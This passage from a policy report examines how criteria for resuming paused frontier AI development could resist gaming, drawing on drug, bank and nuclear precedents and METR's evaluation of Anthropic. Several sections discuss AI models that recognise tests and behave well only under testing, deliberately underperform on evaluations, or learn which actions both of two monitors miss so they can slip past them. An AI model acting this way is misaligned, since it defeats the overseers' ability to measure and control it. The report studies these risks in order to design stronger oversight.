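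It can also be hard to say what counts as the same model. Carpenter and Ezell note that people can change a model's risks by retraining it slightly or building it into a larger system, so a regulator has to decide which changes need a new approval. In one respect, though, a model is easier to identify than a drug, because a developer can store the exact weights and an auditor can confirm that the developer is using the version that passed. This helps less after a pause, when a developer mostly wants to train a new model.

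The ability to reverse an approval carries over only partly. A developer can cut off access to its own copies of a model within minutes, far faster than the FDA got Makena off the market. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone may steal a model that fails its tests, whereas a drug that fails its trials stays off the market. Withdrawing permission would do nothing about the stolen copy. Mehta adds that central banks can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a misaligned AI system that is spreading.

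In the early draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) expects AI policies to be easier to reverse than drug policies because fewer institutions have grown up around them. That seems right, but repealing a bad rule would not undo harm it had already allowed. Promises to check later are also weak protection. Carpenter cites an analysis of drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 that found more than seven in ten of the follow-up commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020.

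### A failure that leaves no data

People can correct a proxy by studying its failures only if those failures are common enough to count and small enough to recover from. The deaths in CAST were a serious harm, but they showed that a surrogate was bad, and doctors could then stop prescribing the drugs. Researchers could compare capital ratios because hundreds of banks had failed and people were still able to study the failures.

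AgencyIQ's *Surrogate endpoints*, a regulatory-news article, gives three reasons why a drug trial may be unable to measure the true outcome: it comes too late, happens too rarely or would be unethical to test. All three would also apply to an AI takeover. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape, which would rule out learning from experience.

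A clean record would be weak evidence of safety for AI, as it is for reactors. In the most extreme case, nobody would survive to record the failure, so every record anyone read would be clean. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter, following the writer Nassim Taleb, calls the Lucretius problem.

Without outcome data, an assessor has to build up the risk from a list of things that could go wrong. If $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ are separate harms that cannot occur together, the total risk is the sum of their probabilities:

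$$P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \cdots) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \cdots$$

Carpenter stresses that this works only if someone can define the harms. Medicine took a century or more to do this, and drug regulators now know, for instance, to check for liver damage and how to measure it. Suppose an AI assessor lists two harms with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% but misses a third with a probability of 2%. The assessor would estimate the total risk at 0.3% when it is actually 2.3%, however carefully they studied the first two harms.

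Reactors are the closest precedent here because severe reactor accidents, like severe AI accidents, are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. AI developers could use probabilistic risk assessment for some safeguards, such as monitors, but the method depends on somebody thinking of the right chain of failures.

The other substitute is to count lesser failures. AI models sometimes take actions without permission, and developers can learn about these within days, so for this kind of misbehaviour AI is better placed than medicine. It is much less clear whether reducing minor misbehaviour also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Blood pressure is a much better surrogate for strokes than for deaths, and a safety test that reliably predicted unauthorised actions could similarly predict little about anything worse. Training might remove the minor failures first, because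 people notice them, and leave a rarer and more serious fault in place.

### A model that can respond to the test

In the three older cases, only people responded to the measure. Being in a trial does not change how a heart drug works, and an upcoming inspection does not slow the corrosion of a reactor lid. AI developers can do everything those people did, such as choosing favourable assumptions or concentrating on whatever the regulator checks, but the model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

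If a developer keeps changing a model until it passes a test, the process favours whatever produces a pass, including good behaviour that appears only in tests. This can happen even if the model has no aims of its own. A model that has aims and recognises a test could also behave well on purpose. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned the first possibility in 2024 as a concern from recent research. Since then, developers have regularly reported that their models recognise tests.

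Oversight could be much harder for AI. At Millstone, Davis-Besse and Chubu, somebody at the company knew about the problem, so a regulator could in principle learn of it from an inspection or a whistleblower. With an AI model, everyone at the company may be honest and still not know about a problem. CAST is closer in this respect, because nobody knew that the drugs were dangerous, but an AI model might behave safely during testing and dangerously afterwards, which the drugs could not do.

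Safeguards may also fail together. Two monitors, like the two valves at Three Mile Island, give much less protection if their failures are not independent. Unlike a reactor, a model could exploit these shared failures. If it had learned which actions both monitors miss, it could get past them almost every time.

Penalties also carry over poorly. Drug companies try to behave well partly because the FDA will judge their future products, and a regulator could similarly fine an AI developer or keep its project closed. But there is no reason to expect a fine to deter the model. It might lead the developer to look harder for problems, or it might lead the developer to avoid finding them.

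The surveys and interviews before the Davis-Besse restart may be a better precedent for AI than the leak rate, because the people answering, like an AI model, could adjust what they said. The best evidence at Davis-Besse was that managers accepted a delay at the company's expense. It isn't obvious what would count as a comparable sacrifice for an AI model, or whether a model that recognised the test would be giving anything up.

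### Copies, logs and planted faults

AI researchers can start a model from exactly the same state thousands of times and change one thing in the prompt, whereas a patient can take part in a trial only once under the same conditions. Repeating a test in this way removes much of the noise. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 120, fewer than one in five of the candidates who passed had a true quality above 120. If each candidate took the test 100 times, with independent noise each time, and the average score counted, that share would rise to about nine in ten.

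Repetition also helps estimate the rate of rare errors. If a model makes no serious error in a million independent runs, its error rate on that kind of task is probably below 3 in a million. A million runs is far more experience than the nuclear industry could collect. But at a rate of 3 in a million, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day would still make 300 serious errors daily.

Repeating a test cannot remove an error that every run shares. If a model recognises the test, the millionth run will be as misleading as the first. A million runs of one model are rather like one drug trial with a million patients. They provide a lot of information about that model, but validating a test requires many different models.

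Complete logs are another advantage. Doctors see trial patients only at appointments, but a developer can record everything a model does on the developer's own computers. OpenAI could replay old tasks in July 2026 because it had kept records of them. Logs don't show why a model did something, and outsiders depend on the developer to share them. But a regulator who suspected a problem could at least check what the model had done.

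AI's most valuable advantage over the three cases may be that researchers can plant faults in a model and check whether an audit finds them, which provides some outcome data without a disaster. Nobody could ethically give patients a drug they knew to be lethal to find out whether a surrogate endpoint would detect the harm. None of the older regulators had anything quite like planted faults, though audits may do worse against accidental ones.

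### What earlier comparisons concluded

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that conditions may not yet exist for effective FDA-style approval of advanced AI. They think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not regard this as permanent, because drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They also give the encouraging example of European drug regulation, which was once less strict than American regulation but moved towards the American standards instead of starting a race to the bottom.

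In the earlier draft, Carpenter asks whether surrogate endpoints could help assess catastrophic AI risk, and suggests research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) as a possible starting point. Researchers had built a program that often needed fewer than twenty attempts to find a jailbreak. Other AI models judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and people checked their judgments. That is a reasonable way to validate a measure of jailbreaks, but it does not show that a model with fewer jailbreaks is less likely to cause a catastrophe, which Prentice's criterion would require.

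The AI Now Institute brought together experts on drugs and AI. The group did not seek a consensus, but many of them concluded that AI does not need an FDA "in that exact form". The institute's report finds that the FDA's approach fits particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. A pause in frontier development would mostly concern general-purpose models, where the fit is worse. The institute also worries about "check-box certification", and points out that doctors and insurers can refuse a drug that the FDA should not have approved. AI has few independent professionals who could do the same.

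For general-purpose models, the AI Now Institute suggests that bank regulation may be a more useful guide. Mehta applies this idea in detail. One measure Mehta proposes multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the highest level in the industry. Because the scores are relative, a model's measured risk can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If a competitor released a model twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the old leader's autonomy score would fall from 1 to 0.5 and its measured risk would halve.

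Mehta expects developers to game such measures as banks gamed risk weights, and proposes floors and outside audits in response. Mehta also admits that ratios and buffers could give false assurance, because AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk. Mehta therefore proposes using exercises to calibrate the measures and possibly disprove them. But these exercises mainly measure how quickly people respond to an incident, so they would not show whether a developer with good scores is less likely to have one.

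Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly about weapons and treaties. A newer group of these works, on domestic safety regulation, is fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt existing methods. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) instead draws a warning from Japan, citing research that found nuclear oversight there before Fukushima let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. Hatz rightly argues that an analogy can be useful despite differences, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. But the review excluded works that made no explicit recommendations for AI, so it can't show how often people tried the comparison and found nothing to recommend.

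### Would the same features appear in proxies that worked?

This report includes the three cases because something went wrong in each. A feature that all three share may be unrelated to the failures, so it is worth checking whether successful proxies also had it.

Companies that sold blood pressure drugs also had a financial interest in the trials and wanted approval, yet blood pressure turned out to be a good surrogate for strokes. Commercial pressure and company involvement are therefore not enough to ruin a proxy, though they may make a weak one worse. A clearer difference is that blood pressure and HIV viral load had more trials behind them than extra heartbeats did. Another is time to adapt, since risk-weighted ratios did well in the early 1990s, when US banks had only just become subject to them.

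AI safety tests do badly on both counts, because they have little outcome data behind them and developers adapt quickly. But this compares only a handful of cases, which differ in many other ways. For example, high blood pressure probably causes strokes, and that causal link may matter more than the number of trials. A proxy can also look successful only because it has not failed yet, as the risk-weighted ratio did in 1993.

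Weak proxies are not rare, at least in medicine. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tried to validate surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one found a strong correlation with survival. Dawoud, Naci and colleagues argue in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation* that drug trials should use surrogates only as a last resort.

A weak surrogate usually does less damage than the one in CAST, and early approval seems to have helped cancer patients on average. A vivid failure can therefore make a proxy look worse than alternatives such as the wide discretion NRC staff had before 1979.

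Hindsight also makes the missed warnings in these cases look more obvious than they were. If 100 plants each report 50 oddities a year, an inspector has 5,000 reports to consider, and only someone who already knows about the hole in the lid at Davis-Besse can go straight to the report of rust-coloured deposits on it. Carpenter and Ezell give a financial example. Supervisors ran stress tests before 2008, so they were measuring roughly the right thing, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The need to test for a housing crash was much easier to see in 2009 than in 2005.

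Hatz notes the related problem that we can't observe how past cases would have turned out under different rules. Nobody knows whether a stricter liquidity rule would have saved Northern Rock, or whether the bank would have found a way around that rule too.

Warnings given before a failure are less vulnerable to hindsight, because nobody needed to know the outcome to take them seriously. Such warnings came from an NRC inspector before Three Mile Island, from whistleblowers inside Chubu and from the Basel Committee itself. The same is true of reports that AI models recognise tests, because developers have published them before any industry-wide restart has depended on such a test.

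## How could resumption criteria be written to resist displacement?

No industry-wide restart has depended on an AI safety test, so whoever writes the criteria can still borrow from drug, bank and nuclear regulators. Several of the fixes those regulators tried would make an AI criterion harder to game, or limit the damage if it turned out to be wrong. They would help much less with a model that behaves differently in use than in testing. Partly for this reason, some critics would rather limit computing power than try to judge safety.

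### Permission that expires

Under accelerated approval, a drug normally stays on sale while its maker's confirmatory trial runs late. A resumption permit could reverse this default, so that delay costs the developer something:

> Permission to train ends 90 days after the restart unless the regulator has accepted the follow-up results listed in the annex. Late results count as failures. A new score on the test that justified the restart is not a follow-up result.

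The last sentence is there because the FDA has sometimes accepted follow-up studies that only measured the same surrogate again. The follow-up should instead measure behaviour in real work, such as how often the model takes actions without permission. The right period depends on how soon such a study could give a clear answer.

Expiry can't undo a theft or a catastrophe that happens in the first 90 days. It also relies on a regulator willing to let a permit lapse when the developer has an unfinished training run and impatient investors.

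Restarting in stages reduces how much is at stake at any one time. A *hold point* is a stage at which work stops until an inspector agrees that it may continue:

The developer pauses training after using 10%, 25% and 50% of the planned computing power, and the inspector tests the model before each restart. Nobody uses the model for other work until it has passed a final test.

This helps with problems that appear only once a project is running, like the decline in workers' attitudes after Davis-Besse restarted. But a dangerous ability could still emerge in the half of training that follows the 50% hold point. Refusal also gets harder as more money is spent, as may have happened to the NRC with nearly finished reactors.

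### Tests that are harder to prepare for

Bank regulators kept both the leverage ratio and risk weights because each covers some of the other's weaknesses. A comparable pair for AI would be the rate of misbehaviour in tests and the rate in logs of real work. In the earlier example of a model that recognised 90% of its tests, an auditor who also sampled the logs would see a tenfold gap. The rule could be:

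> The auditor reports both rates, and a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on the other. If the two rates differ by more than a factor of two, the project stays closed until the auditor confirms the reason.

But a paused project produces few new logs, so the rate in real work would have to be measured on an older model or in a small trial. A model that behaved well whenever anyone might later check its work would also score well on both measures.

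Keeping the tests secret would stop developers from training on the answers. The AI Futures Project recommends some private benchmarks for this reason. It also worries that companies will make a model underperform on purpose when a high capability score would bring tighter limits. Its suggested checks are to train the model further on the relevant tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and to have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. For a safety test, the wording might be:

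> The auditor chooses the tasks after the developer has submitted the final weights, and publishes the tasks after use. A developer may submit one version every three months.

Without the limit on submissions, a developer could keep retaking a noisy test until it passed by chance. Publishing used tasks lets outsiders judge their quality, but the auditor then has to keep writing new ones. None of this stops a model from recognising a test, since it can do that without having seen the task before.

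### Fixing the standard before the pause

Agreeing on a standard after the trigger is difficult because the developer is losing money every week. One solution is to settle the main terms early, which OpenAI had not done before its July restart:

> Before any pause begins, the regulator publishes the sample size, the pass mark and the definition of a failure. It may relax them during a pause only after giving public reasons and waiting 60 days.

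The trigger may be a failure nobody foresaw, so a test written in advance could fail to cover it. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of controls partly because they go out of date. It is probably best to set the procedure and the burden of proof in advance, and to choose the test's content once people know what went wrong. The NRC's current restart procedure works roughly this way.

### How many replays are enough?

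Suppose a developer pauses because its model got around the safeguards, and the developer can resume only if new safeguards catch all replayed failures. This criterion doesn't specify how many failures have to be replayed, so it is less strict than it sounds.

Let $p$ be the share of failures that the new safeguards miss. If the replays are independent, the chance of catching all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

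$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| Replays, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So safeguards that catch 20 out of 20 failures in a test might still miss one in seven overall. Safeguards that miss 10% of failures have a 12% chance of catching all 20. If the developer gets five attempts, each with fresh replays, the chance of catching all 20 at least once rises to 48%.

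Even good safeguards can easily fail a test that allows no misses when the sample is large. Safeguards with a true miss rate of 1 in 5,000 have only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 replays without a miss. A regulator could instead allow one miss in about 4,750 replays. This gives the same 0.1% upper bound on the miss rate but raises these safeguards' chance of passing to 75%.

The replays also have to be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 slight variations on five incidents, the result may provide little more evidence than five replays, and catching five out of five only gives an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate.

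A bigger problem is that the calculation treats future failures as random draws from the same pool as the replays. Suppose a share $q$ of future failures are of new kinds, and the safeguards miss a share $m$ of those. The overall miss rate is then

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,m$$

The replays put a limit on $p$ but provide no information about $q$ or $m$. If 10% of future failures are new in kind and the safeguards miss half of them, the overall miss rate is at least 5%, even if $p$ is zero. Running three million replays instead of 3,000 would not lower that minimum. OpenAI's July replay covered only known kinds of failure, so a larger sample would have had the same limitation.

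A better criterion would claim less and check more:

> 1. The auditor selects at least 300 failures at random, each from a separate incident, and the safeguards catch all of them. Every miss counts, however mild.
> 2. The auditor also invents kinds of failure that the developer has not seen, and the safeguards catch at least 90% of each kind.
> 3. The permission covers only the kinds of task in the sample.
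> 4. After the restart, the auditor checks a random sample of the project's logs every week. The permission ends if the auditor finds a serious failure that the safeguards missed.

The first item supports a miss rate below about 1% for known kinds of failure. The others are meant to estimate $m$ and keep $q$ small, but an auditor may not think of the kind of failure that eventually occurs. Checking logs is also slow. If the safeguards miss a serious failure in one task in 10,000, an auditor who checks 1,000 tasks a week has about a 10% chance of finding one each week.

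### What METR could see at Anthropic

Most of these clauses require an auditor who can see inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic had begun to give METR such access by mid-October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

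METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of what outsiders can learn this way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

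METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

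A doubling matters because it is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

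METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. When reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, a threshold of two is not much use unless the rule specifies which analysis applies.

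Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. That risk is a serious weakness in any arrangement that a company can end.

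Readers can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress has sped up, because the published benchmark analysis supports this and METR was willing to contradict its host. They cannot check METR's overall estimate of two or the 80%. Because the assessment measured speed, even the full evidence would not show whether a paused project could safely resume.

Outside reviewers can still improve a company's case. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. A resumption auditor should be able to reject a weak argument even when its conclusion is probably true.

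Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Anthropic replies that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A clause could accommodate both concerns:

> Evaluators may read any record and interview any employee in private. The developer may redact the public report but not the regulator's copy. The public report lists every redaction and every refused request.

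This would let a regulator check the evaluators' reasoning, though the public would still have to trust the regulator. The regulator might also fail to understand what it saw, as the NRC inspectors did at Davis-Besse.

### Should a pause depend on a measurable criterion?

Supporters of measurable criteria worry that a pause without them will end when the pressure becomes too great, or will never end. Pachocki's proposed limits, for example, would include a stated milestone for exceeding them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. Leicht favours controlling the speed of development instead, but warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version. A published criterion also gives developers a target and makes it obvious when one of them restarts early.

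In the comment on Manheim's post, Stein-Perlman thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If that is right, a measurable criterion could be worse than none, because a developer would eventually meet it and the regulator would have no grounds to refuse.

Supporters can answer this by making the criterion necessary but not sufficient, so that the regulator could refuse a developer that met it but could not approve one that didn't. This limits the regulator's discretion to approve, where commercial pressure is strongest, although a very cautious regulator could still keep a safe project closed. Developers could also remain liable for harm after meeting the criterion. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Liability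 would give developers a reason to care about more than meeting the criterion, but no court could remedy an AI takeover.

Stein-Perlman's first choice is a compute cap, and the second is a delay before companies use new models. Neither would require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps to delays but would ideally combine them, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has more effect later.

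These limits are proxies too, and companies could game them. The AI Futures Project describes how a company could have an outside firm generate training data with computing power that counts as serving customers, then buy the data. A company could also label capabilities research as safety research. The Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so that competitors would benefit from any capabilities work hidden in it.

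Auditing computing power is probably easier than auditing safety, but still difficult. In a supplement to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough, and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported the permitted 15% could actually be using 21%. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delays need similar audits, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored computers.

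Supporters of safety criteria can also reply that someone will eventually have to decide whether to raise the cap, and on what evidence. Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that year to set up something more durable.

The critics' best response is that postponing the decision is valuable because researchers may have better evidence later. A government could also raise a cap gradually, so that no single decision would matter as much as ending a full pause. The two approaches are compatible, since a cap could apply whenever no developer can meet the safety criterion or a permit has expired. This would slow dangerous work without requiring anyone to overstate the evidence.
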